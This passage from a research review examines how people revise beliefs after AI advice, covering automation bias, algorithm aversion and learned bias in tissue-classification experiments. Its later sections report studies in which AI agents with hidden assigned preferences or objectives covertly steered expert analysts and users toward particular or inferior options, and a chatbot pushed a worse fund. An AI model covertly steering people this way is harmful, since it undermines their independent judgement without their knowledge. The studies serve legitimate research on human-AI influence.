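The experiment by Kovach and colleagues gives the most detailed recent evidence on labels. They showed 377 US residents photographs of 160 faces and asked how likely each person was to have been over 21 when the picture was taken. An "AI Assistant" then recommended either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answer. A bonus depended on one randomly chosen answer, equally likely to be a first or a final one, so participants had a reason to take both seriously.

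Of the 60,252 pairs of beliefs, 98.1 per cent were weakly consistent with the recommendation, meaning that the person either moved towards it or didn't move. People almost never moved away from the advice, but this figure gives little indication of how much they used it. On average they moved 7 percentage points towards it.

The size of the revision varied widely around that average. When the recommendation agreed with a belief already near 0 or 100 per cent, people hardly revised it, as one would expect. They revised such a belief a lot when the recommendation contradicted it, but revised a belief near the middle only a little when contradicted. Kovach and colleagues told half of the participants how often the AI was right, which was 83 per cent of the time for people over 21 and 70 per cent for people under 21. These figures allow a rough comparison with Bayes' rule.

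| First belief that the person is over 21 | Recommendation | Average final belief | Bayes' rule, if the label were independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Over 21 | 31.8% | 7% |
| about 45% | Over 21 | about 53% | 69% |
| about 55% | Under 21 | about 47% | 23% |
| 97.6% | Under 21 | 77.6% | 91% |

By this standard, people who were nearly certain gave the advice too much weight and people who were unsure gave it too little. But the AI worked from the same photograph as they did, so the last column isn't exactly the right answer. Some of the large changes in belief may be sensible. First beliefs were on the correct side of 50 per cent only 61.8 per cent of the time, so a participant who reported 2.5 per cent may well have been overconfident, and a contrary recommendation gave them good reason to suspect they had misread the face. The small changes near 50 per cent are harder to justify,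 because those participants had only weak beliefs of their own to set against the AI's advice.

Kovach and colleagues note that a Bayesian account flexible enough to allow any kind of dependence between the two sources can fit almost anything short of complete certainty, which makes it rather uninformative. They prefer a rule called "weighted inertial updating", in which a person treats the label as a condition that their belief ought to meet, finds the nearest belief that meets it, and moves part of the way there. Someone whose belief already meets the condition keeps that belief.

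People seem to have stopped revising their beliefs once these were above about 62 per cent after "Over 21", or below about 31 per cent after "Under 21". The averages in the table fit this quite well. Participants who started at 2.5 or 45 per cent moved about half of the way to 62, and those who started at 97.6 or 55 per cent moved about a third of the way to 31. This rule and a related one were also better than the Bayesian model at predicting beliefs that the researchers had left out of the fitting. However, only 46.7 per cent of individual participants passed the test for having a stopping point of their own.

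Changed answers are therefore a poor measure of changed beliefs. An experiment that recorded only "over" or "under" would miss an average move from 97.6 to 77.6 per cent, because both figures are above 50, but would detect a much smaller move from 45 to 53 per cent.

The advice raised the share of participants' beliefs on the correct side of 50 per cent from 61.8 to 66.2 per cent. But the AI's recommendations were right 76.3 per cent of the time, and 91 per cent of participants ended with less accurate beliefs than if they had copied every label. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) describes a study in *Communications Psychology* with a similar conclusion, that people adapt their use of advice but still use it less than they could.

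Endoscopists in an older experiment by Reverberi and colleagues did better than the radiologists. These doctors, who examine the bowel with a camera, weighted the AI's opinion by its reliability, roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Both groups were experts, so expertise alone doesn't seem to guarantee that people weigh advice correctly.

### Beliefs about the adviser

People can only weigh an AI's advice by how accurate they believe the AI is, which may differ from its true accuracy. A clinician whose initial estimate is 30 per cent should raise it to 50 per cent if she thinks the AI is right 70 per cent of the time, to 63 if she thinks 80, and to 79 if she thinks 90. Two people who look at the same sample, start from the same estimate and reason equally well can therefore reach very different final estimates. Someone who revises an estimate too far after advice may have weighed the advice correctly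 but overestimated the adviser's accuracy.

Telling people the facts can do little to change these beliefs. In the age experiment, participants who were told that the AI was right about 76 per cent of the time later estimated its accuracy at 68.2 per cent on average. Those who were not told estimated it at 67.0 per cent, and the difference was not significant. The information also made no meaningful difference to how participants revised their beliefs about the faces.

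Advice can also change what a person believes about the adviser. Suppose the clinician thinks the AI is equally likely to be good (right 80 per cent of the time) or useless (right half of the time). She is 99 per cent sure that a sample is healthy, but the AI labels it positive. A good AI would do this about 21 per cent of the time and a useless one 50 per cent of the time, so her estimate of the chance that the AI is good should fall from 50 to 29 per cent. If she had been only 70 per cent sure, it should have fallen to 43 per cent. Without feedback on who was right, she can judge the AI only by comparing its answers with her own, so a confident but mistaken clinician will rationally lose trust in a good AI. Kovach and colleagues looked for this effect and found hints that people revised their judgement of the face less after a recommendation that seemed wrong to them, but the association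 almost vanished once they controlled for other factors.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human–AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) studied beliefs about the adviser directly. The 240 participants used a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The AI had a different fixed accuracy on each task, and participants reported how accurate they thought it was as they worked.

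A standard Bayesian model of such learning treats a belief about the AI's accuracy as a tally of imagined successes and failures. Someone who starts with 7 imagined successes and 3 failures expects the AI to be right 70 per cent of the time. If it then gets 5 of 10 real cases right, the tally becomes 12 successes out of 20, and the belief should drop to 60 per cent. Biswas and colleagues found that people moved in the correct direction at about half the Bayesian rate, which in this example would leave them at about 65 per cent. A larger starting tally would make a person slower to change, so strong prior opinions about AI may explain part of this apparent sluggishness.

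Participants also carried their opinions from one task to the next. Each additional 10 points of belief in the AI at the end of one task went with a starting belief 3 to 4 points higher on the next. Someone impressed by the grammar checking would therefore trust the travel plans more before seeing any. Biswas and colleagues expect a rational user to reset their belief for each task, but this seems too strict, because the same system does both tasks and good performance on one is some evidence of competence on the other. How much belief to carry over depends on how closely the two abilities are related, which most users have no way of knowing.

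Participants' beliefs about the AI's accuracy largely determined whether they accepted its output or acted for themselves. The role of self-confidence is less clear. Biswas and colleagues write in their abstract that self-confidence reduced reliance even when beliefs about the AI were held constant, but they write in their introduction that it did not predict reliance once they controlled for those beliefs.

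Reputation matters as well as experience. The review *Advice from artificial intelligence* concludes that people use an AI's advice more when they regard the AI as expert, and that they may judge the company behind it too. In one retirement-investment task, people's opinion of the firm's expertise influenced how much they used its AI's advice.

A person's belief about an adviser can outlast any particular case, so it is easy to confuse with learned bias. But once an AI is switched off, a person with excessive faith in it no longer has its advice to rely on.

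### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

People might also give advice more or less weight just because it comes from a machine. A bias against machines is usually called "algorithm aversion", but *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* collects published definitions that differ widely. Some require only a preference for human advice, which may follow from a belief that humans are more accurate. Others require people to prefer the human even when they understand that the algorithm does better, and that preference is plainly a mistake.

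A 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey popularized the idea that people avoid algorithms after seeing them err. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* proposes that people expect machines to be perfect, so they take one error as proof of a basic defect, whereas they attribute a human's error to circumstances. Another explanation in the literature is that people regard human errors as random and algorithmic errors as systematic.

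The second belief is sometimes true. In the original tissue task, the AI mislabels every 40/60 sample, so one error on that mixture predicts the next, whereas a human colleague who makes a mistake once may not repeat it. A sharp loss of confidence after a single machine error can therefore be rational, but not if it extends to the five mixtures that the AI always labels correctly.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, argued that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement. More recent judge-advisor research tends to support this. Darrah, Cheung and colleagues, in *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, report appreciation and no aversion, and *Does algorithm aversion occur in advice taking?* describes the evidence for aversion in such experiments as scarce. The design of the experiments may partly explain this. If aversion arises mainly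 when people have watched the algorithm make mistakes, it is unlikely to appear in an experiment that shows them only the algorithm's advice.

The American Marketing Association's *When consumers prefer human advice over AI and what policymakers should know* describes a meta-analysis that found evidence of aversion to AI advice in some circumstances. People generally preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to act on it, but rated AI advice as equally valid when they were only evaluating it. They were also more open to AI advice when the stakes were low or the matter seemed remote. On this evidence, aversion should be strongest when people have their own money at risk.

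Experiments with real money have not supported this, at least once people have seen the advice. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) reports three experiments in which 1,176 participants received investment recommendations from ChatGPT or from a financial professional. Participants were more satisfied with ChatGPT's recommendations and followed them more often than the professional's. Yet when they could choose their adviser, most chose the professional. The paper attributes this difference to people being unsure what an AI can do until they see its recommendations.

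Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes of City St George's, University of London, found a similar gap in three experiments with more than 1,250 people, published in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*. Antipov (2026) describes the design in *Ненавидите нейросети?* ("Do you hate neural networks?"). Participants first said whether they would rather have financial advice from a person or an AI, and most preferred a person. They then studied an investment and made a provisional decision. After receiving advice from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser, they could change the amount they invested. Their gains and losses were real. In all three experiments, AI advice changed their decisions about as much as human advice did.

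In one of the experiments, which also measured trust, people who trusted AI less had a stronger preference for a human adviser but were no less responsive to the AI's advice. Musso and Kappes suggest that people may dislike the technology for reasons that have little to do with whether a particular recommendation seems useful. If so, general scepticism about AI does little to protect people from its bad advice.

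*AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2023), an earlier poster by the same two researchers, reports two investment experiments. In the first, with 138 people, the average preference was 56.78 on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer an AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human), a slight preference for humans. The average weight of advice was 0.43, with no difference between human and AI advisers, although people with strong preferences gave more weight to the kind of adviser they favoured. The second experiment, with 578 people, replicated these results. Regression to the mean might inflate the 0.43, but it shouldn't affect the comparison between the advisers.

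Musso and Kappes found that both advisers moved people equally, but they did not examine whether the AI's advice was accurate or profitable, so their result can't show whether 0.43 was too much or too little. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, avoided this problem by using two imaginary index funds, one of which was better in every respect. An AI chatbot raised the share of correct choices by over 20 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by almost 30 when it promoted the worse one. Human advisers, who had a financial incentive to persuade, were significantly less persuasive.

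The chatbot was just as influential when Greubel and colleagues presented it as a bank's own and disclosed the bank's interest. This is hard to reconcile with Bayes' rule. If a bank's chatbot would promote the same fund whether or not it was the better one, its recommendation has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's belief about which fund is better. The arguments in the conversation might still contain useful information, but an honest comparison of these two funds could only favour the better one.

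Persuasive advice doesn't always change what people do. Cheung (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had participants discuss a charitable donation with an AI chatbot or another person, or decide without advice. Participants judged the AI advisers more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, but also more sycophantic, and the AI advisers gave more facts and reasons. Donations did not differ across the three conditions. Perhaps people know what they want to give and don't think a machine could have better evidence about that, though they may well think it could about a fund.

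*Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* points out that most research on algorithm aversion and appreciation uses one-shot decisions. People who use an AI every day also learn from its results, and may draw the wrong conclusions from them. In the first of the paper's five studies, experienced participants recommended the option that was better most of the time, even when occasional bad outcomes made it worse on average. People might likewise trust an AI too much if it has many small successes and a few large failures.

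An investor may shift money in line with advice without changing their beliefs. For example, someone may put more into a fund because an adviser recommended it, while still expecting it to do badly.

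## Going along or being persuaded: telling compliance from changed belief

An investor can follow advice without believing it, and in the data from most experiments this compliance looks the same as a change of mind.

If the clinician first calls a 40/60 sample negative and then switches to match the label, she may have been persuaded, complied to avoid explaining herself to her supervisor, or copied the label without looking again. All three would produce the same pair of recorded answers, but they need different remedies. Better information about the AI's accuracy might stop her from being persuaded too easily, but it won't help if she already has the right belief and is afraid to act on it.

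### Asking again in private

Social psychologists studying why people agree with a group faced a similar problem. In 1955 Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard separated "normative" influence, where people go along to meet others' expectations, from "informational" influence, where they treat others' answers as evidence. Their participants compared the lengths of lines after learning that others had given wrong answers. They made fewer errors when they could answer anonymously, so some of the agreement was probably compliance. But they still made some errors, which suggests that some people had come to doubt what they saw.

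In 1958, Herbert Kelman developed the distinction between complying with a view and accepting it. In his account, people who merely comply express the view only while whoever influenced them is watching, whereas people who accept it hold it even when no one is. This suggests testing which has happened by asking the person again in private, without the source. If they go back to their old answer, they were probably complying, and if they keep the new one, they have probably accepted it.

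The meaning of "in private" is less obvious when the advice comes from a machine. The clinician has no reason to fear the AI's disapproval, but the hospital may log every case in which she overrules it, and a lawyer may read that log after a missed cancer. Switching off the AI doesn't make her answer private if her supervisor can still see it. People may also comply without any audience because disagreeing takes effort. In Beck and colleagues' study, for example, some participants had to correct every figure they flagged.

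### What a count of switches measures

Many studies of "automation bias" ask people for an answer, show them advice, and count how often they switch from a correct answer to a wrong recommendation. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) presents this method as a way to isolate automation bias from other biases. The method does exclude people who would have been wrong anyway. But in any human-first protocol, participants work out their own answer before they see the advice, so they have little chance to accept it unchecked, and most of the switches counted are belief revision or compliance.

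The 2026 study of 236 West Point cadets, *What is Human in Judgment?*, used this design. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They then received a recommendation from what they believed was either an AI or a human analyst. The researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. After a reminder of their first answer, the cadets could keep or change it. The comparison group was 702 young people with some university education, drawn from an earlier survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*).

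Cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was not. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference to them. This looks more like weighing evidence than deferring to a machine. The public switched at nearly the same rate however the adviser was described.

The headline switching rates, 3.9 per cent for cadets and 9.0 per cent for the public, understate how often wrong advice changed participants' answers. They come from the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to identify the aircraft, but they include rounds in which the AI was right. For wrong advice alone, the researchers' statistical model estimates rates of 8.3 and 18.2 per cent. Even these seem to include rounds in which the participant's first answer was already wrong and matched the advice, leaving no reason to switch.

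The same problem affects the finding that both groups often rejected correct advice. About nine in ten rounds with correct AI advice were counted as rejections, but in many of them the participant had probably already answered correctly and had no reason to switch.

There is also no way to tell how many people would have changed their answers without advice, because participants could not revise in the rounds that had no recommendation. Recording a first answer may have made people harder to influence. Participants in Deutsch and Gerard's study were much less likely to go along with others when they wrote down their own judgement before learning what the others had said. Switch counts may therefore understate the effect of advice on people who have not yet committed to an answer.

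Rosbach and colleagues left a longer gap between the two answers. Their 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, and did so again two weeks later with an AI's estimates on the screen. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25 per cent as the true figure, because one kind of DNA test needs at least that share of tumour cells. In about 7 per cent of the 560 assisted estimates, an expert who had been right alone was now wrong along with the AI. (This is a share of all assisted estimates, so the share of correct judgements that wrong advice overturned must be higher.)

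Whether a change counts as automation bias depends largely on where the threshold lies. If the true figure is 30 per cent and an expert moves from 28 to 24 after seeing an AI estimate of 20, the change counts. A move from 60 to 30 after the same advice does not count if the true figure is 60, even though the change is much larger. Experts might also move by four points just because they are looking at the image afresh after two weeks.

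To measure influence without a threshold, Rosbach and colleagues fitted a weighted-averaging model:

assisted estimate = *a* + *b* × (first estimate) + *c* × (AI estimate) + an adjustment for each expert + error.

Experts gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own. Under time pressure they gave it more weight, though still slightly less than their own first estimate. They did not switch to wrong answers more often under time pressure, but when they did, they ended up further from the truth.

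However, *c* could be positive even if every expert ignored the AI. The experts and the AI examined the same images, so their estimates should all tend towards the true percentage, with some error. The experts' second estimates will too, so the AI's estimate will help to predict them even if it has no influence. If the experts and the AI were equally accurate and their errors were unrelated, the model would give their estimates equal weights without any influence. The experts did become more accurate with the AI, so it probably influenced them. To find out how much, the researchers would have needed a group that repeated the task without it.

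### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Experts often have to make decisions with no single right answer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) points out that when experts hand work to an AI agent, people usually assume that the experts still make these decisions themselves. *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, which Anthropic published in October 2026, reports a randomised trial that tested this assumption.

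Fifty professional analysts spent about an hour working with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on data from a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidised an advisory service for farms, and its board wanted to know whether to extend or end it. The board would extend the service if productivity rose by about 3 to 4 per cent, but it had not defined productivity. The analysts therefore had to make four analytical decisions before they could give a recommendation. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) reproduces the options.

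| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Changes over time in enrolled and other farms | Levels of productivity, with statistical adjustment |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms | All members |
| Weighting | Every farm equally | Farms by their production |
| Recommendation | Roll out | Discontinue |

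For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The analysts did not know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, the agent's hidden instructions required it to be honest, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent expected without any influence. An analyst was 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option if the agent favoured it than if the agent favoured the alternative. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect.

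Analysts who had already taken a side switched 60 per cent of the time when the agent disagreed with them and about 7 per cent of the time when it agreed, so they seldom switched of their own accord. This comparison provides the control that the cadet study lacked, but it rests on few cases. The agent stated its position first in 77 per cent of the 200 decisions, so the analyst could have spoken first in at most about 46. On 39 per cent of decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

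The agent's influence on the final recommendation was smaller and less certain. Its assigned preference between rolling out and discontinuing made a difference of 17 points, and a gap that large would arise about 7 times in 100 even if the preference had no effect. But the agent's preferences on the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common recommendation. This second analysis was exploratory, meaning the researchers had not committed to it in advance.

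The earlier decisions can affect the recommendation. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026) notes that each choice could move the estimated gain by several percentage points. Suppose the gain is 5 per cent by one measure and 2 per cent by another. An analyst who accepts the agent's choice of measure can then apply the board's threshold independently and still reach the recommendation that the coin flip selected.

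The trial was limited to one task with synthetic data, and its analysts knew the methods but not the subject. Herdagdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. They also assigned the agent a preference. Ordinary agents may not be neutral either, since one with no assigned preference chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. If so, they would push many users in the same direction.

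Working closely with the agent was reasonable. IT之家 reports that 6 per cent of the analyses done with AI had serious flaws, compared with 55 per cent of those done without it. But only 11 people worked without AI, and 新智元 reports that this was their own choice, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

### Why the trial leaves the question open

Herdagdelen and colleagues do not settle whether the analysts "were persuaded or went along". Both options were defensible, so choosing the agent's option does not show that an analyst ignored contrary evidence. Most analysts had not stated a view before the agent did, so there was often no earlier belief to compare with the later one. Some may have had no preference. An analyst who thinks two measures are equally good and takes the one the agent suggests has neither been persuaded that it is better nor gone against their own judgement.

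One possible sign of compliance was an analyst recommending a policy that did not fit their own estimate, such as ending the service after finding a gain above the threshold. This happened 23 points more often when the agent favoured the mismatched policy, but the difference was statistically uncertain (p = 0.11). Analysts could also have had good reasons for departing from their estimates.

The analysts' explanations are also ambiguous. Afterwards they recalled most of their decisions accurately, and 52 per cent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77 per cent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. The arguments may have convinced them, or they may have followed the agent first and borrowed its arguments when asked for reasons.

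People can leave the agent out of an explanation without being dishonest or lacking self-knowledge. Someone who accepts a colleague's argument for measuring yield per hectare will often give the argument without naming the colleague. But explanations can also be wrong about what influenced a decision. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which manipulated listing prices influenced estate agents' property valuations as much as students'. The students admitted this, but the estate agents largely denied it and credited the property's features and their own professional judgement.

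People's opinions of an adviser are also a poor measure of its influence. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues in which 233 people rated their options before and after consulting an AI. Some of the AIs had a hidden objective to promote an inferior option, and these multiplied the odds that people would prefer it by roughly 5 to 8. Between 76 and 87 per cent of participants still called these AIs helpful. The change in ratings suggests that people had changed their minds, since the AI couldn't reward or punish them. But they gave the second rating straight after the advice, so we don't know how many would have stuck to it later.

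### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Marcoccia and colleagues found stronger signs of real belief. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, because the AI they used got nearly all of these wrong. In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36 and 44 per cent of the questions, compared with 6 and 3 per cent when people could consult the AI.

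The advice did more than fill gaps in people's knowledge. Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, people answered 27.5 per cent of the questions correctly without AI and only 9.2 per cent with it. The AI must therefore have displaced at least two-thirds of the correct answers people would otherwise have given. But Marcoccia and colleagues did not ask for a first answer, so we can't tell whether participants gave up an answer they had thought of or never tried to remember one. The researchers also did not record whether anyone checked the AI's answers elsewhere.

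One of the experiments asked participants how confident they were in each answer. Without money at stake, confidence averaged 29.6 out of 100 for people without AI and 75.9 for people with it. Such a large increase is hard to explain by compliance alone, because people who copied the AI's answer while doubting it could have reported low confidence. But people who trusted the AI could also have been confident without ever thinking about the question.

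Confidence ratings also have problems. People without AI declined to answer only 17 per cent of the questions in this experiment, far fewer than in the first two, and Marcoccia and colleagues suspected that asking about confidence had encouraged guessing. The results also depend on when researchers ask. In Rosbach and colleagues' study, experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied less on the AI, while those who were more confident in their assisted estimates relied on it more. In the Anthropic trial, the analysts who always followed the agent were as confident in their recommendations as everyone else, so confidence ratings would not have identified them.

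Three of the film experiments also tested whether money changed people's answers. Some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Under this rule, answering pays only if the chance of being right is above 50 per cent. The table shows the results of the experiment in which participants saw a reminder of the payments before every question.

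| | Declined to answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 32% | 28% |
| No AI, payment | 41% | 27% |
| AI available, no payment | 2% | 11% |
| AI available, payment | 8% | 16% |

With payment, people who could use the AI were right on 16 per cent of the questions and wrong on 76 per cent, losing an average of 6 cents per question. People without AI lost about half a cent. Anyone who privately doubted the AI could have avoided the loss by declining to answer, so most of those who followed it probably believed it. In the experiment that measured confidence, people with AI reported an average confidence of 73.5 when money was at stake. If they thought they had a 73.5 per cent chance of being right, answering was sensible. But 10 cents may have been too little for some people to care about.

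Payment made people somewhat less reliant on the AI. They requested its advice for 4.5 of the six questions on average, down from 5.3, and gave more correct answers. In the last experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, payment still raised the share of correct answers from 7 to 14 per cent. The researchers had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of payment on people's willingness to decline, but they did not find this.

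The reason payment helped is unclear. Some people may have been going along with the AI and started giving their real opinion once it was worth money. Others may have believed the AI until the payment made them try harder to remember the film. An experiment with images could separate these explanations by announcing the payment only after the image and the advice had disappeared. The payment could then still encourage participants to report what they believed, but it couldn't lead them to examine the image more carefully.

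### What a private retest could separate

A private retest removes some reasons to comply, but its result depends on whether the person can see the case again. Suppose a researcher asks the clinician about the 40/60 sample a second time, with the AI off, her answer anonymous, and a cash reward for being right.

| Why she changed her answer to "positive" | Retest with the sample hidden | Retest with the sample shown |
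|---|---|---|
| She copied the label without a proper check | "Positive", because she has little else to go on | "Negative", if she now examines the cells |
| She complied | "Negative" | "Negative" |
| The label persuaded her | "Positive" | "Positive", unless the new look changes her mind |

If the researcher only shows her the sample again, a return to "negative" could mean that she had complied or that she had not checked. If the researcher only asks with the sample hidden, "positive" could mean that she was persuaded or that she had not checked. Asking first with the sample hidden and then with it shown could separate all three explanations, at least in principle. (New samples would test for learned bias instead.)

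In practice the results would be harder to interpret. The clinician may remember the label, or repeat her last answer to be consistent. She may also have forgotten why she doubted the label. The researcher would again need a comparison group that never saw a label, to show how many people change their answers on a second look anyway.

The Anthropic trial could include a similar follow-up. A few weeks later, the researchers could ask the analysts, anonymously and without the agent, which measure of productivity they would now choose for the cooperative. If the agent's arguments had persuaded them, its randomly assigned preference should still predict their choices almost as well as before. If they had only gone along with it, the 72-point difference should shrink towards zero. Analysts with no preference might repeat their earlier choice out of habit, so the researchers would also need to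 ask how strongly they preferred it.

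## Learned bias: experiments on judgements made without the advice

To find out whether earlier advice has changed how the clinician judges new samples, researchers need her to judge new samples without advice, rather than the same sample again. Vicente and Matute tested for this change in 2023 by switching off the AI partway through the tissue task. Glickman and Sharot mostly left the AI on, but had people answer each case before seeing the AI's answer. In both sets of experiments, people's own judgements moved towards the AI's errors.

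### Switching off the AI

Vicente and Matute made sure that everyone knew the rule before the task began. Participants practised on 12 samples and had to classify at least five of the last six correctly. For some, a majority of dark cells meant disease, and for others a majority of light cells did, so a general tendency to say "positive" couldn't explain the results.

The first experiment, with 169 psychology students, tested the effect of the labels only while they were on the screen. The AI labelled the first ten samples correctly, which gave it a good record before its first mistake. Students with the AI then misclassified an average of about two of the ten 40/60 samples, compared with fewer than one for students without it.

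The second experiment added a test for learned bias. After classifying 60 samples, 199 online participants classified 25 more without any labels. People who had used the AI misclassified 35 per cent of the 40/60 samples with the labels on screen and 18 per cent after the labels were removed. In a control group that never had the AI, the rates were 6 and 5 per cent. Errors among the AI users roughly halved when the advice stopped but were still more than three times as common as in the control group.

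The bias was concentrated in a minority of participants, so these averages don't describe a typical one. Each person classified only five 40/60 samples after the AI advice stopped, and error rates had a mean of 18% and a standard deviation of 31 percentage points. That much variation is possible only if more than half of the group got all five right and some people got most of them wrong.

In the third experiment, 197 people classified 40 samples with the AI and 40 without it. Some started with the AI and others without it, and a notice on the screen told them whether it was on. Those who started with the AI misclassified 37 per cent of the 40/60 samples when they had its labels and 33 per cent afterwards, without them. Those who started without the AI misclassified 7 per cent before they saw any labels.

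Vicente and Matute found no significant fall in errors when the AI was turned off, but errors may still have fallen. The error rate had been rising while the labels were on the screen, so it was above 37 per cent just before the AI was turned off, and the test came fairly close to significance (p = 0.085). It is unclear why so much more of the bias survived than in the second experiment. One possible reason is that the AI was now wrong on a quarter of the samples instead of a sixth, so people learned from a higher proportion of wrong labels, but the two experiments also differed in other ways.

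Practising alone first did not protect people from the AI's wrong labels, although Vicente and Matute had expected it to make them harder to mislead. After people had judged forty samples unaided, their error rate on the 40/60 samples rose from 7 to 37 per cent once they had the AI's advice, the same as for people who had the AI from the start. However, this group never went back to working alone, so the experiment can't show whether practice protects people from a bias that outlasts the advice.

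In the second experiment, 58 per cent of participants who used the AI said they had noticed it make errors, and in the third 81 per cent did. In the first two experiments, people who made more errors on the 40/60 samples also rated the AI as more helpful and more accurate. Trust in the AI may not have caused these errors, because participants gave the ratings at the end, when those who had accepted its labels on the 40/60 samples would have had little reason to think it was ever wrong. In the third experiment, the ratings and the errors were unrelated.

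### Samples that the AI had never labelled

All the samples in the unaided phase were new images, but the 40/60 samples were of a familiar type. A stricter test is for transfer, meaning whether the bias also appears in types of case on which participants have had no advice. Vicente and Matute included five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells. The rule gives no answer for these, and the AI had never labelled one.

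In the second experiment, people who had used the AI classified an average of 2.91 of the five in the direction of its mistake, compared with 2.15 in the control group. In the third, the averages were 3.72 for people who had just used the AI and 2.65 for people who had not yet seen it. If dark cells meant disease, for example, people who had used the AI were more likely to call an evenly mixed sample positive.

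Here the bias carried over to images similar to those the AI had labelled. A 50/50 sample lies between the 40/60 and 60/40 samples, both of which the AI had called positive. Anyone who had accepted those labels would naturally call the 50/50 sample positive too. We can't tell from these results whether the bias would carry over to another disease or to images that look quite different.

To a lesser extent, some people also seem to have extended the AI's mistake in the other direction, to the 30/70 samples. The AI had labelled all of these correctly. In the third experiment, people who had used the AI misclassified 5 per cent of them when they worked alone, while people who had not yet seen it misclassified almost none.

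### Medical students

Psychology students and online workers have little at stake in a fictitious diagnosis, but medical students might take more care because the task resembles their future work. Vicente and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment in 2025 with 86 first-year and third-year medical students, half of whom had the AI's advice for the first 60 samples. The researchers told the students nothing about the AI's accuracy and gave them no feedback on their answers.

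The students were no less influenced by the AI's mistakes. They misclassified 35 per cent of the 40/60 samples with the AI and 26 per cent afterwards, while the control group misclassified 1 per cent in both phases. After the AI was turned off, they also classified 76 per cent of the 50/50 samples in the direction of its mistake, compared with 39 per cent in the control group.

On the samples that the AI had labelled correctly, the students who had used it did slightly better afterwards than the control group, with an error rate close to zero compared with about 2 per cent. Vicente and colleagues interpret this as a modest gain in skill, which would mean that the same AI improved students' judgement of some samples and worsened it for others.

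*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons for caution. The control group's score was nearly perfect, which left little room for improvement. The statistical test treated every answer as independent, although each student gave many. The 43 control students classified 15 such samples each, 645 in all, so an error rate of 2 per cent is only about 13 wrong answers, and two or three inattentive students could have given most of them.

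This objection is much less serious for the 40/60 samples. About 11 of the 43 students would have to be affected to produce an error rate of 26 per cent, even if each of them got all five wrong.

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues also note that the gain and the harm could have the same cause. A student who has become readier to call a mixed sample positive will get more 60/40 samples right and more 40/60 samples wrong. The third experiment from 2023 fits this explanation. When working alone, people who had used the AI misclassified fewer 60/40 samples than people who had not yet seen it (1 per cent against 4 per cent), but more 30/70 samples. If the AI had taught them to see the cells more accurately, they should have improved on both.

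### Reversing the AI's mistake

In the experiments from 2023 and 2025, the AI always labelled samples with a light majority as mostly dark. Dark cells may stand out more, so this mistake may have been unusually easy to pass on. In 2026, Vicente and Matute reversed the error in two of the three experiments they designed to test warnings about AI errors. The AI mislabelled the 60/40 samples and got the 40/60 samples right.

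The last of these experiments included a control group without the AI. The 84 people who used the AI without a warning misclassified 35 per cent of the 60/40 samples while they could see its labels and 24 per cent afterwards. The control group's rates were 4 and 6 per cent. People who had used the AI also tended to classify the 50/50 samples in the new direction of its mistake. Because the bias reversed when the AI's mistake did, a general tendency to notice dark cells could not explain it.

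The table brings together the four comparisons that included both an unaided phase and people who had not used the AI.

| Experiment | Errors on the mislabelled type, with the AI | Same people, AI off | People who had not used the AI | 50/50 samples classified the AI's way, after using it and without having used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicente and Matute, 2023, second experiment | 35% | 18% | 5% | 58% and 43% |
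| Vicente and Matute, 2023, third experiment | 37% | 33% | 7% | 74% and 53% |
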